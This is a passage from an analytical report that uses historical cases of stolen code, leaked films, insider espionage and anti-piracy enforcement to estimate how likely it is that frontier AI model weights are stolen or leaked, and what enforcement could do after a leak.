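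Governments have overlooked thefts too. In August 2016 an unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools. Reuters' *Probe of Leaked U.S. NSA Hacking Tools Examines Operative's 'Mistake'* (2016) reports that investigators suspected an NSA operative had carelessly left the tools on a remote computer. Security Affairs adds that the NSA had known about the mistake, made about three years earlier, but had not warned the makers of the affected products. The agency had set up sensors to detect anyone else using the tools, but they picked up nothing, according to Dark Reading's *FBI Probes Dumping Of NSA Hack Tools On Public Site* (2016). This account comes from anonymous officials, and nobody has publicly settled how the tools got out. The CIA also lost hacking tools in the Vault 7 leak of 2017.

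A Chinese hacking group had meanwhile been using a copy of another NSA tool. *The Story of Jian* (Itkin and Cohen, 2021) traces this copy, an exploit called Jian, to its source. In March 2017, Microsoft had patched the flaw that Jian attacked and attributed the exploit to a Chinese group known as APT31. Jian collected many details about the version of Windows it was running on but used only three of them, which was unusual for the Chinese exploits the researchers had seen. They searched for other programs containing the same table of Windows versions as Jian and found two files among the NSA tools that the Shadow Brokers had published in April 2017. One of them, EpMe, attacked the same flaw as Jian and dated from 2013 or earlier. The core of Jian was dated October 2014. Itkin and Cohen conclude that APT31 had obtained the NSA's actual files by then, more than two years before the public leak.

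The Shadow Brokers' release alone suggests that EpMe stayed secret for about four years. If the NSA wrote it in 2013, the true figure is less than two. The public learned in 2021 that Jian was a copy of EpMe. Itkin and Cohen could compare the two only because the Shadow Brokers had published the original. Without that leak, people would probably still think Jian was a Chinese invention.

Another Chinese group, Buckeye, used a version of an NSA backdoor called DoublePulsar against a target in Hong Kong on 31 March 2016, over a year before the Shadow Brokers released it. Symantec's *Buckeye* says the group may have reconstructed the tool from network traffic captured during an NSA attack. The NSA has to place its tools on other people's computers to use them, so each operation gives the target a chance to copy them. An AI company can answer customers over the internet without sending them the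 model's weights, so customers don't get the same chance to copy the weights.

A patch could limit the damage from EternalBlue, the NSA's stolen Windows exploit, but no patch can stop stolen model weights from working. The NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years, and according to The Next Web's *NSA knew about the vulnerability exploited by NotPetya for over 5 years* (2017), it told Microsoft about the flaw only after someone had stolen the tool. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, a month before EternalBlue became public, but the WannaCry attack in May still reached many computers whose owners had not installed it.

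### A stockpile with its survivors included

Ablon and Bogart, who estimated that exploits last 6.9 years on average, avoided one weakness of the table by including secrets that nobody exposed. Their exploits came from a single private group, which they call BUSBY, and covered 2002 to 2016. Over that period, outsiders found and disclosed the flaws behind about 40 per cent of the exploits. In a typical year they found the flaws behind about 5.7 per cent of the stockpile, and in a typical 90 days under 1 per cent.

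The yearly figure of 5.7 per cent is less than half what the average life implies. At a constant rate, an average of 6.9 years means that about 13.5 per cent of exploits die within a year. The two figures cover different exploits. To calculate the average life, Ablon and Bogart left out exploits whose status was uncertain and those whose flaw had disappeared when someone rewrote the software, but the yearly stockpile includes both. The 5.7 per cent is also the median of the yearly figures, so a few very bad years hardly affect it. The lower figure probably understates the risk to a secret that people are actively hunting for.

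Logan Brown, head of the exploit seller Exodus Intelligence, told Motherboard (*Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*) that the lifetimes he saw averaged closer to one year and never exceeded three. The gap between his figures and BUSBY's may be partly due to how many people knew each flaw. Exodus sold a subscription feed of flaws, whereas BUSBY's own researchers found most of the flaws it used. BUSBY also bought nine exploits from outsiders. Seven died, at an average age of just under a year and a half, and the other two disappeared when the software was rewritten. The sample is very small, but like Brown's estimate, it suggests shorter lifetimes.

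Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* raises a more basic objection. The study measures how often a flaw becomes public, while critics of government stockpiles mainly worry that a hostile agency will find the same flaw and keep it secret. Ablon and Bogart accept that others may already know about some of their "living" exploits. Their data contain no discoveries that were kept secret, and the record of stolen code similarly contains few thefts that were kept secret.

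The developers' experience of leaks is a better guide to model weights than these lifetimes are, because nobody can rediscover weights by chance. None of the developers Ablon and Bogart interviewed believed that a leak had killed one of their exploits. This is modest evidence that small, specialised groups can keep files secret for years, though the developers do not see what their customers do with the exploits.

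### Secrets that lasted decades

Police forces and other emergency services in more than 100 countries use TETRA, a radio standard that the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published in the 1990s. The standard is public, but ETSI kept the encryption methods secret. According to Zero Day's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, only radio manufacturers and others who signed a strict confidentiality agreement could see them. The methods did not leak publicly for more than 25 years.

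The secret was also embarrassing, because the weakest cipher, TEA1, appeared to use an 80-bit key but secretly shortened it to 32 bits. That leaves about 4 billion possible keys, few enough for an ordinary computer to try them all within minutes. One of the cipher's developers said the change was necessary to get export approval and was clearly visible in the code, according to Crypto Museum. So engineers at several competing companies could have seen the weakness at any time, but none is known to have published it.

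Three researchers at the Dutch security firm Midnight Blue finally extracted the ciphers without help from the people who held them. Hackaday's *Did TETRA Have a Backdoor Hidden in Encrypted Police and Military Radios* (2023) reports that they bought a Motorola radio on eBay. A flaw in one of its interfaces let them run their own code on the main processor, and from there they reached the signal-processing chip that did the encryption. According to Asecuritysite's *TETRA BURST* (2023), they spent over 18 months warning those affected before announcing the weaknesses in July 2023. Crypto Museum's *TETRA:BURST* (2023) dates the publication of the ciphers' code to 9 August.

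TETRA failed in the same way as the locks on films, through reverse engineering of a product on open sale. An intelligence service could have bought the same radio twenty years earlier, and would have had good reason to keep any extraction secret, since it could then listen to foreign police. The 26 years in the table are the time until the first known extraction, and the true time may be much shorter.

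Some corporate source code that was never for sale has stayed private just as long. Google's search-ranking code dates from 1998 and Oracle's database code from the late 1970s, and neither has had a known public leak, although thousands of employees have worked on them. But code can be stolen without leaking publicly. In January 2010, Google announced that intruders from China had stolen some of its intellectual property, reportedly including the program that handled users' passwords, and that code did not appear on the internet.

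### Why some secrets lasted longer

The number of people who hold a secret is a poor guide to how long it lasts. One studio held *Half-Life 2* for four years, while many companies held the TETRA ciphers for about 26. Grimes's formula gives a rough idea of how reliable the TETRA engineers must have been if 1,000 people knew the ciphers. At his highest rate of exposure per person, half of all secrets with that many holders would leak within about three years, and about one in 400 would last 26 years. At his lowest rate, about 90 per cent would last that long. Nobody has published the real number of holders, but the TETRA case fits the lowest rate far better.

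The people who knew the TETRA ciphers had signed nondisclosure agreements, earned their living from the radios and had little to gain from exposing the ciphers. Few outsiders were looking for them. By contrast, students badly wanted the Unix source code, and gamers had been waiting for *Half-Life 2*. Frontier weights are in similarly high demand, and the people who want them resemble those who wanted the NSA's tools.

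Sharing source code adds risk because the owner cannot see how well its partners guard their copies. Microsoft's own network was intact while part of Windows circulated on the internet. AI developers that run their models on cloud companies' servers also depend on someone else's security, though a cloud company would lose far more from a leak than a small partner like Mainsoft. Several owners made the crucial mistake themselves. Twitch misconfigured a server, and an NSA operative may have left tools where strangers could find them. These were routine lapses, and a large organisation that handles a secret every day has many opportunities to make similar mistakes.

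### What the known cases leave out

The table is a biased sample, because it contains hardly any secrets that survived. If ten companies like Twitch each had private code over a ten-year period and one lost it, the yearly loss rate is about 1 per cent. With a hundred such companies and still only one loss, it is 0.1 per cent. Nobody has counted the companies, so there is no way to tell from the table which rate is closer to the truth.

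The table also contains hardly any thieves who kept quiet. Lapsus$ wanted a ransom, YamaTough boasted and the Shadow Brokers tried to hold an auction. Google disclosed a theft in 2010 that the thief had kept hidden, but no owner did so in any of the ten cases here. Symantec, whose business included detecting intruders, failed to recognise a theft from its own servers. A foreign intelligence service that copied a frontier model would have no reason to publish the weights or ask for money, so its theft would be missing from a table like this one until somebody discovered it by other means.

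## How often do insiders let secrets out?

A foreign intelligence service that wants a company's secret file can break into the company's computers or find someone who already has access. These insiders include employees, contractors and the staff of partners, and copying files may be part of their job. Before a film is released, the studio has to trust a limited number of people with a valuable file, as an AI developer does. Film leaks are also fairly easy to count, because pirates publish what they get.

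### Unreleased films

*Analysis of Security Vulnerabilities in the Movie Production and Distribution Process* (Byers, Cranor and colleagues, 2003) looked for pirated copies of 312 films that had reached the American box office top 50 between January 2002 and June 2003. It found 183 of them on a website where volunteers listed genuine copies on file-sharing networks and the date each one appeared. The researchers downloaded about 5 per cent of each copy, and observers examined the 285 usable samples for signs of their origin. A copy counted as an insider leak if it appeared before the film opened in cinemas, came from a DVD that was not yet on sale, or showed signs of coming from inside the industry, such as an unfinished edit or the text that studios put on copies for critics and awards voters.

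By these criteria, insiders had leaked 77 per cent of the samples. But Byers and colleagues counted everyone in the supply chain except the final customer as an insider, including shop assistants who took a DVD home early as well as film editors. Many of the leaks came in the last month before the DVD went on sale, and the researchers attributed most of these to pressing plants, distributors, shops and awards voters. The 77 per cent could be slightly too high, because a few leaks may have come from ordinary customers of shops that broke the release date, or too low, because some leakers probably removed the studio's markings.

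Insiders were the source of 77 per cent of the leaks, but that figure doesn't measure what share of insiders leak. Only seven of the 312 films, about 2 per cent, were on the website before they opened in cinemas, though many people had handled each of them by then. The true number of early leaks is certainly higher, because the site listed copies days or weeks late and usually left out poor ones. The film industry's trade association counted 28 films that someone had recorded with a camcorder at a preview and put into circulation before the opening, all between May 2002 and March 2003. Even so, most of the popular films of those years seem to have reached cinemas without leaking.

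*The Hulk* did leak, appearing online with unfinished computer graphics two weeks before its opening in June 2003. An employee of one of the studio's suppliers, a Manhattan advertising firm promoting the film, had given a tape to a friend. The friend passed it to Kerry Gonzalez, who posted it. Gonzalez had blacked out the security tags in the corner of the picture, but the studio identified the source from what remained of them. The employee probably never intended to put the film on the internet.

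Leaks also varied a lot between studios. The website listed 15 of Universal's 18 films, 9 of Miramax's 23 and none of Sony Pictures Classics' 7. Demand probably explains part of this, since the Sony Pictures Classics films averaged about $3 million at the box office and Universal's averaged $76 million. But it doesn't explain everything, because 6 of Fox Searchlight's 8 films were listed and they averaged $19 million, slightly less than Miramax's.

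### Oscar screeners

Andy Baio, a writer and programmer, has tracked leaks of Oscar-nominated films since 2003. Studios used to send thousands of awards voters a DVD of each contender, called a screener, often while the film was still in cinemas. /Film's *Fewer Oscar Screeners Leaked Online This Year Than EVER Before* gives Baio's median time from cinema release to first leak as 21 days in 2010, up from 11 the year before. In 2015 the average was 25 days, according to TorrentFreak's *95% Of Oscar Contenders Leaked on Pirate Sites Already* (2015), and in 2016 the median was nine days. The 2015 figure is not directly comparable with the others, because a few slow leaks, such as that of *The Grand Budapest Hotel* after 88 days, can pull an average well above the median.

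These periods start when the film opens, so they leave out the months when insiders had already kept it secret. They mostly measure how soon pirates could get a watchable copy of a film already in cinemas. The median fell sharply after 2020, and TorrentFreak's *Pirated Oscar Screeners Have Become a Rare Breed* explains that more than half of the 2022 nominees had premiered on streaming services, where pirates can usually copy a film on release day.

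Baio's count of screeners is better evidence about insiders. Screeners of 89 per cent of the nominated films leaked in 2003 and 2004, but only 33 per cent in 2015, according to Techdirt's *Analysis Of Pirated Oscar Movies Shows They're Almost All Available… In HD*. *Pirating the 2011 Oscars* (2011) gives 41 per cent for 2010 and 38 per cent for 2011, counting only leaks before the nominations. By 2021 the share was below 10 per cent. Pirates had found better copies elsewhere, so the decline doesn't show that voters had become more trustworthy. In 2022 only three screeners leaked, yet 88 per cent of the nominees were available in high quality weeks before the ceremony.

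Studios marked each screener so that they could trace a leak to its recipient, but the recipient may not have been the one who leaked it. TorrentFreak reported in 2015 that nearly all the pirated screeners seemed to come from copies meant for members of the Academy, which awards the Oscars. The BBC's *How the Oscars became high season for film piracy* suggested in 2017 that people along the supply chain had probably copied the screeners before they reached the members.

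### Theft by staff

Many insiders who steal secrets want nobody to notice, unlike pirates, who want an audience. The theft of the CIA's hacking tools had elements of both. In April 2016 Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer, copied the agency's collection of tools from a backup. The CIA learned of the theft nearly eleven months later, when WikiLeaks began publishing the collection as Vault 7 in March 2017. An internal CIA review in October 2017 found that staff had shared administrator passwords and that the network had no effective controls on removable drives. It estimated the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The upper figure is seventeen times the size of a model with a trillion weights stored at two bytes each. According to the review, the agency might still not have known about the theft if a foreign state had taken the tools and not published them. A jury convicted Schulte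 in 2022.

The best-documented case of an employee stealing from an AI developer is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential documents to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The documents covered Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer, but the charges did not involve any model's weights. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another. In December 2023, about nineteen months after he began copying the documents and less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded them to his own computer. Prosecutors charged him in March 2024.

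In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intention to benefit a foreign government. The judge threw out part of the conviction in August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and found too little evidence that Ding meant to help the Chinese state. The seven trade-secret counts stood, and Ding was sentenced to one day less than twelve months in prison (Business Today, 2026). Business Today gives his fine as $25,000, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives $2,500. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s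 company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The judge's description makes the case more worrying in one respect, because even a disorganised thief kept copying for about eleven months inside one of the world's most technically capable companies.

Spies who work for governments often last longer. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) uses public records to study 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences, including leaks to the press and illegal exports. The table shows how long they spied, grouped by when they started.

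| Length of spying | Began 1947–1979 (68 people) | Began 1980–1989 (74 people) | Began 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught before passing anything on | 9% | 39% | 28% |
| Less than 1 year | 20% | 13% | 21% |
| 1 to 4.9 years | 34% | 22% | 33% |
| 5 years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |

Of the 48 people in the latest group who passed information on, 34 did so for at least a year. A model's weights may be worth stealing for only a few months, so a spy who lasts a year at an AI company could be there that whole time. John Walker, a US Navy radioman, spied for almost two decades before his arrest in 1985.

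Herbig finds it heartening that the share of long careers has halved since the early Cold War, but the method may explain some of the decline. The study ended in 2015, so someone who started spying in 2013 could not have reached five years, and someone who started in 2005 and is still undetected is not in the data. Spies who were never caught are missing from all three groups, and they are likely to be the most successful.

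Since 1990, 59 per cent of the spies in the study have volunteered. Of those who were recruited, 41 per cent were recruited through family or friends and the rest through a foreign intelligence service. Money was the most common motive but applied to only 28 per cent, and 68 per cent received no payment. Some 44 per cent held no current security clearance when they began. They relied on accomplices, memory, theft or documents kept from earlier jobs, so a list of people with authorised access would have missed some of them.

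### The rate per person

Estimating a company's risk from individual cases requires knowing how likely any given employee is to leak secrets or be compromised. Two published estimates are very far apart. Grimes's model of exposed conspiracies implies a yearly chance per person of between about one in 250,000 and one in 4,000. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, assumes that one in 200 key staff at the leading American AI company is compromised, rising to a peak of one in 100 in 2026.

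Dean counts employees as compromised if they are actively leaking sensitive information to the rival country, whether willingly or under coercion. Dean calls the 0.5 per cent, or five in a thousand, "roughly consistent" with the number of spies among the thousand most important people on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Dean puts the staff with access to the most valuable information at about 1,000 in 2024 and 2,000 in 2026, so the assumption amounts to five compromised people at first and twenty at the peak.

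Grimes's formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, also gives the chance that at least one of *N* people is compromised, if each independently has the same chance *p*. For 100 people at 0.5 per cent each, the chance that none is compromised is 0.995^100, or about 61 per cent, so the chance that at least one is compromised is about 39 per cent. The table applies the formula to both estimates.

| Estimate | Chance per person | 100 people | 200 people | 1,000 people |
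|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grimes, lowest | 0.0004% a year | 0.04% | 0.08% | 0.4% |
| Grimes, highest | 0.025% a year | 2% | 5% | 22% |
| Dean, starting value | 0.5% at any time | 39% | 63% | over 99% |
| Dean, peak | 1% at any time | 63% | 87% | over 99.9% |

Dean's starting value is about twenty times Grimes's highest rate and more than a thousand times the lowest, partly because the two use different units. Grimes gives the yearly chance that someone exposes the secret, while Dean gives the share of people who are compromised at a given moment, some of whom may have been spying for years. If a steady 0.5 per cent of staff are compromised and the average spy lasts three years, about 0.17 per cent of staff become compromised each year, which is still about seven times Grimes's highest rate.

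The choice of whom to count makes a bigger difference. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people. Five spies are 0.5 per cent of the thousand most important, but at most 0.005 per cent of the whole workforce, which falls inside Grimes's range. Grimes included many people who knew little, while Dean counts only those whom a foreign service would most want to recruit. A company protecting weights is concerned with the people who can reach the file, so Dean's narrower count suits it better. But the resulting rate is less reliable, because it comes from a handful of spies in one wartime project, when the country they spied for was an American ally.

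The two estimates also concern different events. Grimes's covers insiders who expose a secret to the public, as Snowden did, while Dean's covers those who secretly pass it to a government. Several insiders can spy on the same secret without it ever becoming public. Grimes's rates are therefore more relevant to a public leak of weights, and Dean's to silent theft, though neither estimate uses data from AI companies.

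Other records give lower rates than Dean's, but each is incomplete. Herbig's latest group contains 67 people over 26 years, or between two and three a year. In 2019, 4.2 million Americans held security clearances, so even if all 67 had held clearances, the rate would be less than one per million per year. This counts only spies whom the authorities caught, and most clearance holders know nothing that a foreign state would pay much for. People who handled Oscar screeners faced little risk and held something many others wanted. If 5,000 people handled the screeners of each film, the 41 per cent leak rate in 2010 implies that about one person in 9,500 leaked a given film. At the 89 per cent rate of 2003 and 2004, it would be about one in 2,300. The figure of 5,000 is a guess, but doubling or halving it would not bring the rate near one in 200.

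The screener figures suggest that most people with access to something valuable don't leak it, even when leaking is easy. Dean's rate would then be plausible only if foreign governments try much harder to recruit insiders than film pirates do, which is likely for frontier AI. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). But recruitment attempts can fail, and 0.5 per cent remains an informed guess.

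### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that people become spies independently of one another, but real spies don't. Walker ran a ring, and many of the recruits Herbig studied came in through relatives and friends. Suppose that compromised staff always come in pairs. A group of 100 then consists of 50 pairs, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of being compromised, and the chance of at least one spy falls from 39 to 22 per cent. The expected number of spies stays the same, but they are concentrated in fewer companies.

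Uncertainty about the rate matters more. The figure of over 99 per cent for 1,000 people holds only if 0.5 per cent is correct. If a rate a hundred times lower is equally likely, the estimate becomes the average of 99 per cent and 5 per cent, or about 52 per cent. Hiring more people does little to change this, because a mistake about the rate applies to the whole staff. The formula is therefore better for comparing a small team with a large one than for concluding that a particular company has a spy.

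### A spy is not yet a stolen file

Dean's assumption is about algorithmic secrets. Dean counts employees who have authorised access to more than a tenth of the most useful 20 kilobytes of information from the past month. Twenty kilobytes is only a few pages of text. Dean says that 2 terabytes of weights is around a million times larger than a 1-kilobyte leak of such material, but it is actually about two billion times larger. A compromised researcher could therefore leak a great deal for years without accessing the weights.

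To steal the weights, a spy has to get access to the whole file, or persuade a colleague who has it, and then carry a copy out of the building or send it over a network, all without setting off an alarm. Dean assumed that around 1,000 employees at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic could interact with weights in their daily research at the end of 2024. Those employees could not necessarily copy the weights, because a company can let staff run experiments while technical limits keep the file on its servers. The spy's employers may also not want the attempt, because a 2-terabyte transfer could quickly expose a valuable source who reports on new methods every month.

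As a rough calculation, suppose that five of 1,000 employees are spies and that each has a 5 per cent chance per year of getting a complete copy out. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23 per cent a year, well below the near-certainty that a spy is present. If each spy's chance is 1 per cent, the chance of a theft drops to about 5 per cent a year. Nobody has published a measured value for a spy's chance of success, which affects the answer as much as the number of spies does.

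Schulte's theft is a reason not to set the estimated rate of insider leaks too low. He had been an administrator on the system he copied, and he removed what may have been many terabytes on his own. Ding took much less data, but Google failed to stop him for a long time, even though he copied the documents to an account on Google's own cloud service. This suggests that a company can miss unusual behaviour by its own staff even on systems it runs.

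### What AI companies did about it

By late 2026 the leading American companies were treating their own staff as a possible route for foreign spies. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation that relied on people familiar with each company's plans. OpenAI had hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". It also kept visitors' meeting rooms separate from those for staff, with different access rules. Anthropic had recruited former intelligence officers for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching employees. Meta had put its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff could not enter, and even senior vice-presidents needed permission to visit.

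Some of these efforts began earlier. In August 2025, OpenAI appointed Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as head of corporate security. Its board includes Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA. In the same year, Anthropic set up a national security advisory council whose members include David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it also uses strict vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk. The companies had some reason for concern. Constantin mentions a bug in an OpenAI meeting room among the incidents that had drawn attention to espionage.

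In the document it filed with the American securities regulator before selling shares to the public in November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had been, and expected to remain, "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities". It also warned that foreign states and competitors might pressure its employees. The statement about false identities describes something that had already happened, unlike the hypothetical risks that companies have a legal incentive to list in such documents. It does not include the number of such applicants or whether any were hired.

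Vetting works best against applicants who lie about who they are, and much less well against people who were honest when they applied. Most of the Americans in Herbig's latest group were volunteers, and a background check can't detect a decision someone makes three years later because of debts, resentment or a relative abroad. Monitoring staff after they join can help, though Ding's case suggests it has to be better than Google's was in 2022.

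Closing off areas is inconvenient, but it reduces the number of people with access, which can lower the risk much more than better vetting does. In a group of 1,000 with a rate of 0.5 per cent, the chance of at least one compromised person is over 99 per cent. Halving the rate through better vetting lowers that chance to 92 per cent, while cutting the group to 100 lowers it to 39 per cent and cutting it to ten lowers it to 5 per cent. Dean expects companies to cut the number of people with access to the latest secrets from about 2,000 to 200 and then 100 during 2027, partly because AI will by then do much of the research. Even so, based on a poll at AI security workshops, Dean considers it plausible that 200 closely watched staff would include a spy or a coerced employee.

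## Can enforcement undo a leak?

Vetting and locked offices can prevent a leak, but once copies are circulating, the owner has to turn to the courts, the police and the companies that host or carry the files. The film and music industries have been doing this for more than 25 years. They have closed large pirate services and persuaded some people to pay, but they have seldom removed a file that many people wanted.

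### Closing the services

Napster, which opened in 1999, let people copy songs directly from each other's computers. Its servers held the index of who had which song. Record companies sued in December 1999, an appeals court mostly sided with them in February 2001, and Napster switched off the service that July. The shutdown stopped the network because nobody could search it without the index. But the songs were still on people's computers, and users moved to programs that did not rely on a central index.

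Grokster distributed one of these programs. Two courts ruled in its favour, partly because it could not control what users did with the software. In June 2005 the US Supreme Court decided that Grokster could be liable anyway, because it had encouraged users to infringe copyright. Grokster closed that November. By then many people were using BitTorrent, a file-sharing method that works without a company running it.

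The Pirate Bay is a Swedish website that indexes files shared over BitTorrent. Police seized its servers in 2006, but it was back within days. A court convicted four men connected with it in 2009. Another raid in 2014 took it offline for about two months, but it was still running a decade later. The site stored only small pieces of data that helped a user's computer find other people who had the files. The index fitted on a memory stick, so anyone with a copy could put it up again somewhere else.

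Megaupload was a cyberlocker, a site that stores users' files and lets them share links to them. It held 25 petabytes, as much as 12,500 models of 2 terabytes each. In January 2012 the US Department of Justice seized its servers, and within days none of the files were available on the site. Several competitors feared the same and stopped letting strangers download their users' files. The seizure removed more copies at once than any other case in this report, but it could not reach copies on other sites or on the computers of people who had already downloaded them.

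Recent enforcement has had the same limits. In July 2025 the FBI seized the web addresses of several sites that offered pirated console games, but this did not remove the copies people already had. In 2026 Denuvo sued the game cracker voices38 without knowing the person's identity.

### Suppressing a number

In February 2007 a hacker found a key to AACS, the copy protection on high-definition discs. The key was 16 bytes long, or 32 digits and letters. In April lawyers for the AACS licensing body began telling websites to remove it. Few people noticed until the news reached Digg, a site where users voted on stories, according to The Tech's *In Web Uproar, DVD Antipiracy Code Spreads Wildly* (2007). Digg deleted posts containing the key and explained its decision on 1 May. Users responded by filling the front page with the key, and at nine that evening Digg gave in.

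The next day, a Google search found 320,000 pages with the key, according to *Does the number have lesson for human rights activists* (Zuckerman, 2007). By Friday there were nearly 700,000. One musician sang the key on YouTube, and a copy stayed in the source code of the Linux operating system until 2024. The film studios had faced a similar problem earlier with DeCSS, the program that unscrambled DVDs. They won a court case against the website 2600, and the site took the program down, but according to The Tech, the code then resurfaced as haiku.

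In Princeton CITP's *AACS Plays Whack-a-Mole with Extracted Key*, the computer scientist Ed Felten pointed out the flaw in the licensing body's plan. The body wanted to stop people from sharing films, which took up more than a gigabyte each. If it couldn't do that, it had no hope of stopping them from sharing a 16-byte key.

Felten's comparison is mildly encouraging for AI developers. A 2-terabyte model is 125 billion times the size of the AACS key, which makes it too large to put in a song or paste into a comment. Websites can find and delete files of that size, and Meta sent takedown requests when the weights of its LLaMA model spread in 2023. Sharing the file directly is also slow, since a home connection uploading at 50 megabits per second needs nearly four days to send one copy. This would discourage most people from passing it on, but a few patient people would be enough to keep it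 available.

### What the closures did to sales

Several groups of economists have measured how enforcement changed what ordinary users bought and which sites they visited. They did not test whether any particular film became impossible to find.

Megaupload closed everywhere at once, so there was no unaffected country to use for comparison. *Gone in 60 Seconds* (Danaher and Smith, 2014) instead compares countries where the site had been more and less popular. In December 2011, nearly 17 per cent of internet users in Spain visited Megaupload or its sister site, compared with under 2 per cent in the United States. If the closure made people buy films, sales should have risen most where the site had been most popular, and they did. Across 12 countries, the digital revenue of three studios was 6.5 to 8.5 per cent higher in the 18 weeks after the closure than it would otherwise have been. The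 pattern did not recur a year later, so the season probably wasn't the cause.

Few of Megaupload's users became customers, though. The two sites had about 24 million monthly visitors in those countries, and closing them produced between 53,500 and 66,400 extra sales and rentals a week, or roughly one for every 400 visitors. The real share was higher, because the data cover only three studios and leave out DVDs and cinemas, but most visitors evidently found another source or did without.

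The closure of kino.to, a German streaming site, had less effect. It mostly linked to films stored elsewhere, and it received 79 per cent of the visits to such sites in Germany when police shut it down in June 2011. *Catch Me if You Can* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2018) used the web browsing records of 5,000 people in each of Germany, France, Italy and the UK. After the closure, kino.to's former users visited pirate sites 27 per cent less than they would have otherwise. For Germans as a whole, the fall was only 4.5 per cent, and visits to legal sources did not rise significantly.

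A new site, kinoX.to, opened about four weeks after the closure and immediately took a fifth of the market. *Online Copyright Enforcement, Consumer Behavior, and Market Structure*, an earlier version of the study by Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, called the fall in piracy "short-lived" and suggested that the market might now be harder to attack, because several sites had replaced one dominant one. The publicity also attracted new users. Among Germans who had never used kino.to, those who read about its closure later visited pirate sites about 35 per cent more. That figure is rough because only 100 people in the sample fitted that description, but the AACS letters had a similar effect.

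### One site or many

British courts provided a better test because they ordered website blocks three times, on different scales. They required internet providers to block the Pirate Bay in 2012, another 19 sites in 2013 and 53 more in 2014. The blocks did not remove any files. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) compared people who had used the blocked sites heavily with people who had used them little or not at all. For 2014 it had data on 24,620 individuals, but for the two earlier years it had only averages for ten groups of users.

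When the Pirate Bay was blocked in 2012, visits to it fell by 80 to 95 per cent, but use of legal sites did not increase. The heaviest users increased their monthly visits to other BitTorrent sites from 80 to 103. Some also turned to virtual private networks (VPNs), which get around a block by making the user appear to be in another country. The two larger rounds of blocking reduced piracy overall, and the people affected used paid streaming sites 7 to 12 per cent more.

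Danaher and colleagues think the number of routes explains the difference. Someone who loses one pirate site probably knows another, but someone who loses twenty has to find a new one, learn to use it and risk malware, so a legal subscription looks more attractive. This also explains the conflict between the Megaupload and kino.to studies. Closing Megaupload removed the files and broke links on many other sites, whereas closing kino.to removed one set of links.

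The supply of legal films may be part of the explanation too. Netflix did not reach Germany until 2014, so kino.to's users had fewer convenient legal alternatives in 2011. In Britain, Netflix had only just launched when the courts blocked the Pirate Bay, and was much better known by the time of the larger blocks. The British comparison therefore can't fully separate the effect of blocking more sites from that of better legal services.

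### Warnings to users

France's 2009 HADOPI law, named after the agency it created, targeted people who copied files. The agency would send two warnings to anyone it caught sharing files and could refer a third offence to a court. *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales* (Danaher, Smith and colleagues, 2014) compared iTunes sales in France with those in five other European countries and found that French sales were 22 to 25 per cent higher than they would have been without the law. The rise began in spring 2009, when the law was in the news, about a year and a half before the agency sent its first warning.

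As a check, the study compared types of music. Sales rose 30 per cent for rap and hip-hop, which people often pirated, and 7 per cent for genres such as classical and jazz. We would expect this difference if the law were responsible, though the estimate for rap and hip-hop was not statistically significant by itself.

*Graduated Response Policy and the Behavior of Digital Pirates* (Arnold, Darmon and colleagues, 2014), based on a survey of 2,000 French internet users in May 2012, reached a different conclusion. On average, respondents put the chance of getting caught at 36 per cent. Those who thought it was higher were no less likely to share files, once the researchers adjusted for how people's own experience of piracy affected their estimates. People who knew many other pirates also tended to move to methods that the agency did not monitor, such as direct downloads. By December 2013 the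 agency had sent 2.4 million first warnings, but only 54 cases had led to legal action.

Both findings could be right. The survey compares people with different beliefs about the risk, so it would miss a change that affected everyone, such as a sense that copying had become less acceptable. Arnold and colleagues suggest that public education caused the rise in sales. Such an effect may fade. According to a summary of earlier research by Danaher and colleagues, a Swedish law raised music sales by 36 per cent for six months, but sales returned to normal when enforcement weakened.

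Some of this research has links to the industries it concerns. The music industry's trade body paid Brett Danaher to present the French results. In an earlier version of the British study, Danaher, Smith and Telang (2018) disclosed that their research centre received gifts from the film industry's association. Danaher told TorrentFreak (*Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*) that he is free to publish his results whether or not the studios like them. The finding that blocking the Pirate Bay did not help legal sites supports him, since it is unlikely to have pleased the studios.

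The summary by Danaher and colleagues also covers the American record industry's lawsuits against individual file-sharers. People became less inclined to share, but most of the music remained available. Deterring some people helps a company that sells music, because each person who gives up piracy might buy something. It is much less useful to a company whose stolen model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, because the people who give up are the ones who wanted the model least.

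### Who could use leaked weights?

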